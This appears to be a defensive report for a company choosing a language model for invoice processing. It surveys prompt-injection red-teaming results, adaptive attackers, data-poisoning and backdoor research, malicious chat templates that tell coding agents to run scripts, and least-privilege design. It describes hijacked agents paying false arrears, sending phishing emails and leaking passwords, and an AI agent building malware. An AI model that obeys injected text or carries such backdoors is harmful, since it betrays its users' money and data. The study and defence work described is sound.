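The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024 resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then had red teamers, people who attack a system to test it, write new attacks for this version. They developed the attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, although the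 red teamers had not designed them for those.

Published defences have failed in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their attack programs repeatedly proposed a prompt, scored the result and revised the prompt, and reached success rates above 90% against most of the defences. For two defences that make the user's instructions more prominent, the rate rose from as low as 1% under AgentDojo's fixed attacks to more than 95%. Nasr and colleagues allowed their attackers a lot of computation and didn't try to measure how much was needed to defeat each defence. Their results therefore show that the defences can fail, but not how many criminals would have the computing resources to defeat them.

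The quality of an adaptive test depends on the quality of its attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built an attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes and copy each other's best ideas, then varied the model behind the agents. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the attack succeeded within a given number of tries.

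| Target model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

A tester with only the weaker attacker would have concluded that Gemini 4 Argon was immune. The first row also shows the attacker learning. If every try had the same chance of success, the success rate would have grown from 13% after 150 tries to about 26% after 320, but it reached 34%.

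These rates are higher than a company should expect in practice. The researchers switched off the Gemini models' external defences and gave the attacker harmless goals, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the agent was booking a tutor. They were testing whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, and a model might well refuse a harmful version of the same instruction. They point out, however, that an attacker could combine several harmless steps to do harm. The researchers work for Google DeepMind, which makes the model that came out best, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

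By contrast, Kurakin and colleagues report that older attacks from Gray Swan's public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. A buyer who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that developers had solved prompt injection.

### The Gray Swan competition

The competition avoided this problem because its attackers were people who could adapt. Gray Swan ran it with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, and it produced the rates of 0.5% to 8.5% mentioned earlier. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that all 13 models were successfully attacked at least once, but some far more often than others.

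Anthropic's models did best. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5, so within this family the more capable models were also more secure. Across all 13 models, capability and security were only weakly related. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. The correlation between science scores and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. The organisers concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. A buyer therefore can't use an ordinary leaderboard instead of a security test.

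Success rates also varied by type of work. Overall, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that call tools, 3.1% on agents that operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks, and 2.5% on coding agents. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on computer-use tasks was 16.2%, nearly double its rate on tool tasks, and Opus 4.5 was also weaker on computer use than on tool use. The invoice company would learn more from the tool-use figures than from the overall ranking.

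After the competition, the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Of the 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% also worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. The organisers suggest that attacks on robust models exploit a more basic weakness in how language models follow instructions. Selection may explain part of the pattern, because an attack has to be unusually good to beat Opus 4.5.

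Testing a strong candidate with attacks that have beaten only weak models reveals little about its security. Attacks that have beaten the strongest candidate are a demanding test for the rest. Criminals also benefit when the same attack works widely. One family of nearly identical attacks, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

The exact rates call for some caution. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. Most models ran with reasoning switched off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5 did not. The organisers also asked developers to turn off external filters, which makes attacks easier than they would be in a real product. Despite these limitations, a difference between 0.5% and 8.5% can still be meaningful, particularly since most models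 faced a similar number of attackers, but a difference between 1.0% and 1.3% might not be.

Those 13 models are now old. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. Gray Swan has since started a public contest with prizes for attacks on production agent software, which should be closer to what a buyer would run.

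### CAISI's assessments of Chinese models

CAISI also tests individual models, particularly Chinese ones. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading US models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

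The US government has a stake in such results. President Trump's AI policy directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This is a reason to check which US models were in the comparison, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. They came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models also did well in the Gray Swan competition. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest model in that competition to hijack, was not included. The US models in this evaluation were therefore some of the most robust, and the factor of 12 would probably have been smaller with Gemini in the group.

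CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which covers an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is less one-sided than CAISI's earlier work. CAISI took 31 public hijacking attacks, picked the most effective one for each combination of model, attacker's goal and route of entry, and tested it on new scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated attacker that searched for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models. The favourable part of this result is more credible because a US agency had little reason to flatter a Chinese model.

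The evidence is thin, though. The test with public attacks covered four goals and three routes (emails, calendar events and documents), and the adaptive test covered one goal and one route, with five runs. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, while the US models ran with the safeguards their developers provide to the public. The comparison is fair for a company deciding between a hosted US product and running GLM-5.2 itself without extra filters, but it doesn't show which model is more robust by itself. CAISI also warns that Z.ai's hosted service might give different results.

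A later version, GLM-5.3, is one of the models that Kurakin and colleagues' agents successfully attacked in 99 of 100 scenarios. The two results don't conflict, because the versions, goals and attackers all differ. But a company that had read only about the 31 failed attacks would have been far too confident in GLM's security.

CAISI doesn't always test for hijacking. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from May 2026, covers only capability and cost.

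### Runs that stop early

An agent can also score well because the test ended before the attack could work. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that type commands into a computer, with 40 long tasks and 56 attacks hidden in places such as file names, configuration files and program output. A language model read the record of each run and judged whether the attack had influenced the agent's actions, while a separate program looked for physical traces, such as a stolen file or a changed password. On average, the language model counted 19.6% of attacks as successful and the program counted 15.4%.

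| Model | Attack success (judge) | Attack success (traces) | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% | 69.3% |

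Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 3.2% makes it appear the most secure of the 19 models, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the score as robustness because the model's runs kept reaching the spending limit and stopping early. Sonnet completed fewer tasks than the smaller Haiku even when nobody was attacking, which is consistent with this explanation. Sonnet's rate is also much higher when measured from the physical traces. The two scores measure different things, but the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with people's and found that the judge tended to miss successful attacks.

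GPT-5 has the opposite profile. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, but often followed the attacker's instructions too, apparently because it treated them as a necessary part of the task. A user who checked only the finished work would see nothing wrong, as with the banking agent that updated the rent correctly but also paid the false arrears.

The software around the model also affects the result. The researchers took combinations of task and attack that had worked in their simple test program and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 (22%) still worked. Some of the drop is probably luck, because in the Gray Swan competition the same attack on the same model often failed the second time. The researchers replayed only attacks that had worked before, so they would have missed any that work only in the commercial products.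 The size of the drop didn't correspond to how vulnerable each model had been in the test program, so a ranking from one program may not hold in another.

### What developers publish

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. The figures below come from cards for models released in 2026.

| Model | Attack success | What the developer measured |
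|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | Coding tasks, 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | Operating a graphical interface, 200 attempts, safeguards on |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 129 browser scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | OpenAI's own indirect attacks, average |

The first two rows, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February card, describe the same model. Without safeguards, a single attempt on the graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts raised this to 78.6%. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. The coding result would have badly misled a company that planned to let Opus 4.6 click through a supplier's website.

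Opus 5, from July, was a clear improvement on the earlier Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark, the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. Two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had rates of 2.6% and 2.8%. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the external benchmark for indirect injection.

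TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% on the Sol, Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. It notes that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the 3.77% for Sol with the 2.0% for Opus 5 doesn't show which model is safer, because the attacks, the scenarios and the number of attempts differ. System cards are more useful for comparing a developer's new model with its old one on the same test.

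Even a zero leaves room for doubt. If an attack works with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent scenarios, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 129 scenarios, the true success rate of attacks like the ones in the test could be as high as 2.3%. Someone with better attacks could succeed more often.

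### What a buyer should test for itself

Published results can help the invoice company draw up its shortlist. A model that is vulnerable to well-known attacks, or that did much worse than other models in a competition, probably isn't worth testing further. For the final choice, the company needs to attack the system it intends to run, with its own instructions, tools and filters around each candidate.

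The company could start with 200 past invoices for which it knows the correct supplier, amount, due date and account. The testers would process them once without attacks, then again with hostile text added in the places listed in the threat model, including the email, the visible and hidden text of the PDF and the file name. The injection tasks should be ones that would harm the company, such as changing an account number or adding a second payment. After each run, a program should compare the draft payments and the supplier file with the right answers, because the model's own summary may omit errors. Runs that crash, time out or hit a spending limit should be recorded separately. The test should also include ordinary lines that look like instructions, such as "less the credit agreed in March", to catch a model that resists attacks only because it ignores such lines.

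Reporting each injection task separately is better than taking an average, as CAISI also advises. Suppose attackers can get model A to redirect a payment in 2% of attempts, and can get model B to redirect a payment in 0.5% of attempts and delay one in another 6%. Attacks succeed more often overall against model B, but if a redirected payment costs €20,000 and a delay costs €40, the average loss per attempt is €400 for A and about €102 for B.

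Each candidate should then face an adaptive attacker that gets the same number of tries, for example 150 per injection task. Any attack that beats the strongest candidate should also be tried on the others. Good attackers are harder to find, because researchers seldom release their adaptive attack programs for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one they could run, Prompt Siren. It broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash with the model's outside defences switched on, while their own attacker, limited to 25 tries, broke 6. A company without security staff would do better to hire red teamers for a few days than to rely on a downloaded tool.

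The number of attempts limits what the company can learn. To distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 8%, it needs roughly 130 independent attempts on each model (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm). Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300. Slight rewordings of one attack aren't independent, so the real requirement is higher. If two candidates' rates are as close as 1% and 2%, the company can reasonably treat them as equally secure and choose on other grounds. It should also keep the test to rerun later, because the provider of a hosted model may replace the model with a new version, and the old results won't necessarily apply.

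## Is it safer to train a model, download one or rent one?

The main ways to get a model differ in whom the company depends on. A company that rents a hosted model has to keep retesting it, because the provider can replace it. Running a downloaded copy avoids this problem, but the company then has to trust a file that somebody else made.

| Route | Who could tamper with the model | Who sees the data it processes | Who can change or withdraw it | What the team can inspect |
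|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | People who supply or label the training data; the team's own staff | The team | The team | Data, code and weights |
| Fine-tune an open-weight model | The original developer and its data suppliers; whoever uploaded the copy; anyone who can reach the fine-tuning data | The team | The team | Weights and fine-tuning data, but rarely the original training data |
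| Run an open-weight model unchanged | The original developer and its data suppliers; whoever uploaded the copy | The team | The team | Weights, but rarely the training data |
| Call a hosted model | The provider and its data suppliers; an intruder in the provider's systems | The team and the provider | The provider | Only the answers |

The table assumes that the team runs the first three routes on its own machines. If the team instead paid a cloud firm to run an open-weight model, the firm would handle the team's data, but the team would still choose the weights and decide when to change them. NCSC and CISA ask teams to check that their route suits their requirements, but don't rank the routes by safety.

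### Training: how many poisoned documents does an attacker need?

Training from scratch gives a team the most control, and it is realistic for a small classifier. Few organisations can afford to train a language model this way, and those that can will need text from the public web, which strangers can edit.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For this model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

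The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. Some of the smaller models got half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained three models for every combination, 72 in all. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise.

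The researchers tested the attack by having each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger. They then compared the perplexity of the continuations, which measures how unpredictable each token is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean data.

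The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones needed. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. So a company that rents a model can still poison it by fine-tuning it on bad data.

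If the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data, a large dataset offers little protection and filtering has to be very good. If a filter catches 90% of planted documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through can plant 2,500, which isn't many for someone who can edit web pages. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia.

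The figure of 250 applies to a very simple backdoor, though. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the poisoned models only wrote gibberish and didn't leak data, and that the largest was far smaller than the leading models. The result therefore doesn't prove that 250 documents could plant a complex data-stealing backdoor in a leading model. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. When they planted a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

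None of these experiments covers a small invoice classifier, but the company should still ask who could add a few hundred examples to its training data. A supplier who sends 12 invoices a year would need two decades, while a dishonest clerk who falsifies 20 corrections a day would need less than three weeks. The NCSC suggests dividing the data so that no single labeller has access to all of it, and keeping old versions of the dataset so that the team can restore one that predates any tampering.

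### Fine-tuning: what comes with the parent model

Most teams that want their own language model fine-tune an open-weight one. They control the new training data but inherit whatever is in the original model, including any backdoor.

Whether fine-tuning removes an inherited backdoor depends a lot on how the attacker made it. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in three small models that judged whether film reviews were positive. The backdoors were meant to make the models reply that they couldn't answer when the trigger appeared. The researchers then fine-tuned each model as an unsuspecting user might, first on clean film reviews and then on maths and programming. The table shows how often the trigger worked at each stage.

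| Model | Rare-word trigger, at release | Rare-word trigger, after clean reviews | Optimised trigger, at release | Optimised trigger, after clean reviews | Optimised trigger, after maths and programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

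Training moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. With a trigger of rare words, the direction that improves the model on clean reviews has little in common with the one that strengthens the backdoor, so clean training tends to gradually remove the backdoor. Cui and colleagues searched for trigger words that brought the two directions closer together, so that ordinary fine-tuning maintains the backdoor along with the model's skill at the task. They mixed some film reviews into the last stage so that the models wouldn't forget the task. When they left these out for the larger Qwen model, the backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, but the model's accuracy on clean reviews also fell, to 81%.

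These models are tiny by current standards, so the exact percentages may differ for larger ones. A detector that monitors the model's internal activity offers a partial defence. It caught 99% of inputs containing the trigger, but also flagged 10% of clean inputs. At that rate, the invoice company would have to check about 200 harmless invoices a month by hand, which it might accept.

Some backdoor triggers contain no suspicious words. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input. The researchers planted a backdoor that makes a model leak its developer's instructions, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. The model still leaked them about 40% of the time when the input met the length condition. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean parent, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

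Fine-tuning can also damage safeguards that the team wanted to keep, even when the new data is harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Most runs used LoRA, which uses less computing power because it trains only a small addition to the weights. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The original Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After LoRA training on 1,600 examples of general instructions or programming tasks, it complied with 34% to 59%. When the researchers trained all the weights, it complied with 54% to 84%. These were undisguised requests. When asked how to rob a bank, for example, one version began with advice on studying the bank's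 security.

Training on school maths or medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, although maths raised OLMo 2 13B's compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 points. Repeating a run with the same data but different random choices also changed compliance by as much as 26 points.

Cao and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. They fitted a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads a model's internal state, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. They applied the same probe to the fine-tuned versions and measured how far apart its scores for the two groups were:

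$$d'=\frac{\text{mean score, harmful}-\text{mean score, harmless}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

At the last token of the request, every fine-tuned version kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests. At the last token before the answer, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38%, while the others kept 87%. So the model still represents that a request is harmful, but this information has less effect on the answer. A team that holds the weights could perhaps use a probe for this information to flag harmful requests, though attackers might learn to fool it.

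Results conflict on whether fine-tuning on maths problems weakens a model's safeguards. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training substantially weakened those of a Llama model, but Cao and colleagues found no such effect with the same model and problems. Different training settings may be responsible. Until someone explains the difference, a team can't assume that any dataset is safe because of its subject, and it needs to repeat its security tests on the fine-tuned model.

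Weaker refusals would be a serious problem in a public chatbot, where anyone can talk to the model. In the invoice system, outsiders mainly want to redirect payments, so resistance to prompt injection matters more, but Cao and colleagues didn't measure it.

A fine-tuned model also shares weaknesses with its parent. If the parent is public, an attacker can study it to prepare attacks on the private version. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, prepared jailbreaks on eight public models. Against fine-tuned versions that the attack had never queried, these succeeded 63% to 89% of the time, depending on the parent. Methods that did not use the parent succeeded at most 40% of the time. For this reason, the NCSC warns that announcing which open model a product uses can make the product easier to attack. Withholding the name is easy but gives little protection, because attackers have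 only a few popular parents to guess from, and some licences, including Meta's for Llama 3, require products to name the model.

### Downloading: what a model file can do

NCSC and CISA tell developers to treat downloaded weights as untrusted code, because some of the file formats used to store these numbers can also run code when loaded. One is pickle, a format built into the programming language Python, which was for years the usual way to save models. A pickle file holds a list of steps for rebuilding an object, and the program that opens the file carries them out. The steps can include calls to almost any function on the computer. An attacker can therefore publish a model that installs spyware as soon as someone loads it, and the model may work perfectly afterwards.

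Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, can't store such steps. The file begins with a header giving the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is plain numbers. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The file can't run code unless the loading program has a bug, but the weights could still contain a backdoor.

A model usually comes with other material besides its weights, and attackers used it in two incidents on Hugging Face in November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model found by the security company JFrog. Its settings file directed the loading program to Python code written to steal passwords. The code ran if the user had switched on an option that allows a model's own code to run. It ran before the program read any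 weights, so a safe weight format would not have stopped it. An AI agent had built the model and published its operator's keys by testing the code on its own machine. Five hours later the same account uploaded another malicious model, this one with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

The other incident did reach users. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. A download doesn't prove an infection, so the title may overstate the number of victims. The models used GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers. A GGUF file includes a chat template, a short script that arranges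 the conversation into the text the model reads.

In two of the models, the attacker had added a program for remotely controlling Windows computers after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model doesn't read. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the program lay dormant until 26 November. The attacker then changed the chat template so that the model began every reply with a command to unpack and start the program. A careless user might paste in the command, and an agent with access to the command line might run it unprompted. The templates of the other three models contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is".

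Five models in 3.27 million is a tiny share, but the scan could only find attacks it was designed to detect. All five were "uncensored" models from two obscure accounts. A team that downloads an official release from its developer's own page runs a much smaller risk.

### What scans, hashes and signatures prove

Several tools help a team check where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it, but these checks are narrower than buyers tend to assume.

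| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Malware scan | The file contains none of the patterns that the scanner knows | New or disguised attacks |
| Hash | The file is identical to another file | Whether the other file is safe |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key signed this exact file | Whether the signer is honest, or has lost the key to a thief |
| Bill of materials | The models, datasets and software that the maker says it used | Whether the list is complete and its items are safe |

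By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five of the models that Düzgün reported. KIberblick, a German website, then checked Ollama, another site that distributes models. Its article *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a model there had the same hash as one of the malicious files. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing a single bit of the file changes the hash. The match was therefore enough to show that Ollama still offered the same file, without the need to download it.

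A team can record the hash of the file it tested and refuse to load any other. In the Windows attack, a team that had locked its version this way before 26 November would never have received the template that starts the hidden program, although the program would still have been on its disk.

A signature identifies who signed the hash. If the invoice company downloads a model signed with Google's key, it knows that nobody altered the file after Google signed it. The signature doesn't show what happened earlier, including whether 250 poisoned documents got into the training data. A bill of materials has the same gap, since it may correctly name a dataset that somebody has poisoned. A bill of materials is most useful after researchers discover that a dataset or parent model is bad, because a company with good records can find out within minutes which of its systems contain it.

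None of these tools is designed to find a backdoor in the weights, and testing rarely finds one either. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model that corrects users who suggest a wrong answer, but agrees with them if the question starts with "Quartz ledger:". A tester would have to guess that phrase. According to the paper, someone who has the weights can read the trigger from them, which would be an advantage of open-weight models over hosted ones. However, the example uses a small model and a fixed phrase, and a trigger based on input length has no phrase to read.

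Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, as CAISI notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2. This matters to a company that relies on those safeguards to restrain its own staff, or that worries about an intruder reaching the server where it stores the weights. It makes little difference when an attacker can only send text to the company's copy of the model.

### Renting: depending on the provider

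With a hosted model, the company doesn't have to open a model file from a stranger, but it does have to send its data to the provider. NCSC and CISA suggest controls such as making users log in and confirm before they send anything sensitive. The invoice system runs without a user, so it would need a fixed rule about what it sends. For instance, it could send each invoice on its own and compare the answer with the supplier file on the company's own computers.

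A court can override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025 the US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those of many API customers. The order stayed in force until September.

The provider can also leak the data. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories and secret keys. The provider's suppliers are another risk. In November 2025 OpenAI told API customers that an intruder at Mixpanel, an analytics firm it used, had taken some customers' names and email addresses, but no prompts or answers. A customer can ask about such arrangements before signing, but it can't inspect them the way it can inspect its own server.

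Changes to the model are harder to notice than a breach that makes the news. Many providers sell dated versions of a model, so a customer can keep using the one it tested until the provider retires it. This protects only against planned updates. Anthropic reported that three faults in the systems that run its models had intermittently made Claude's answers worse during August and early September 2025. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Neither the weights nor the model's name had changed, so a customer could have caught the problem only by checking the answers, for example by running the same 200 test invoices every week.

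Providers also have outages, such as the one that disrupted ChatGPT and OpenAI's API for hours in June 2025. A service that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. The invoice company could tolerate that if the hours were spread out, since its finance director accepts a day's delay, but a hospital that used a model to sort emergency cases could not.

A customer that rents a model can lose it permanently, for reasons that have nothing to do with its own conduct. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude 3 models that Windsurf, a maker of programming software, had been buying. Windsurf's chief executive said the company got less than five days' notice. At the time, the press was reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, planned to buy Windsurf.

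NCSC and CISA say teams should be ready to switch critical systems to an alternative. The invoice company's simplest alternative is to have a clerk read the invoices. About 95 arrive each working day, which would take a little over six hours at four minutes each. A second hosted model would be faster, but the company would have to test it against the same attacks as the first. Otherwise an attacker could wait for an outage and send the forged invoice then.

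### Are open or hosted models safer to build on?

A hosted model can be safer because attackers don't have its weights. Without them, they can't compute an attack directly and have to send queries, which the provider can monitor and block. The provider can also add filters around the model and fix a weakness for all its customers at once. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that downloaded models have no central monitoring or quick way to receive such fixes, and that anyone can study them offline for as long as they like. The most resistant models in the hijacking tests described earlier were also hosted.

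Supporters of open models reply that a company renting a model has to take the provider's word about the training data, the filters and the monitoring. With open weights, the company can keep its data on its own systems, keep using the version it tested, examine the model's internal activity and harden the model further. No provider can withdraw a copy already on the company's disk. Independent researchers can also study the weights and publish what they find.

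Both arguments have weak points. Hiding the weights doesn't stop an attacker from renting the same model to practise on, and an attack that works on a popular hosted model may work on thousands of customers. A provider's fixes also put a customer's old test results in doubt. On the other side, the freedom to inspect a model is little use to a company with nobody qualified to do it, and even an expert can't tell what billions of weights mean by reading them. A frozen model keeps its flaws. The company also has to protect the server, which may be the weakest part of the arrangement.

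The safest choice depends on the threat model. If the main danger is a stranger who sends hostile text, the evidence currently favors a leading hosted model. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, for example, the hosted Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks far better than the open-weight GLM-5.3. That gap reflects how much developers have invested in hardening, so it could narrow. A company without security staff also has good reason to rent, because a large provider probably protects its servers better than the company would.

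If the main danger is that someone reads the data, there is a stronger case for running the model on the organisation's own machines. A hospital with patient records or a law firm with sealed documents may not be allowed to send them out at all. The case is also stronger for organisations that can't risk losing access to the model, such as the operator of a remote plant with an unreliable connection, or a company whose government is on bad terms with the provider's.

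Neither renting nor downloading a model is clearly safer against backdoors. Renting removes the risk that an unknown uploader tampered with the model, but the hosted version and the official open version both depend on the developer and the web text it trained on. A company that trains a small classifier on its own records avoids relying on either, if such a classifier can do the job.

The invoice company's most likely attacker is a stranger with an email account, which favours renting. Its invoices are confidential but less sensitive than medical records. However, a large supplier's contract could forbid the company to share prices with third parties, which could reverse the choice, so somebody should read the contracts before the engineers compare models.

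## How far can the rest of the system make up for a model that can be fooled?

Somebody can probably write a message that fools whichever model the invoice company rents. Even the most resistant model in the Gray Swan competition was fooled in about one in 200 attempts. David C of the NCSC thinks developers may never remove prompt injection completely, so a design should limit what a fooled model can do. He adds that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

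### Why a language model can't keep instructions and data apart

The defence against SQL injection is to send the database a command with a placeholder for the user's text, such as a supplier's name. The database parses the command before filling in the placeholder, so the text can't change what the command does.

A language model has no such stage, so any token in a supplier's email can influence what it writes next. Developers insert markers to show where the instructions end and the email begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples to treat the text on either side differently. It can fail to do so with a new kind of text. Developers also can't train the model to ignore the email entirely, because it has to change the amount when the email contains "less the credit agreed in March".

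David C prefers to compare prompt injection with the "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He also worries that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which dates from the 1990s. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had adopted databases without protecting them, and safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches.

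### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task needs. A simple version for language models is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. David C takes this version from an online discussion between Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista.

In the invoice system, a stranger may only submit an invoice. A model reading a stranger's email should therefore be able to show a clerk a draft, but not send mail or edit the supplier file. It also shouldn't have access to other suppliers' prices while it reads the email, because the stranger can't look those up.

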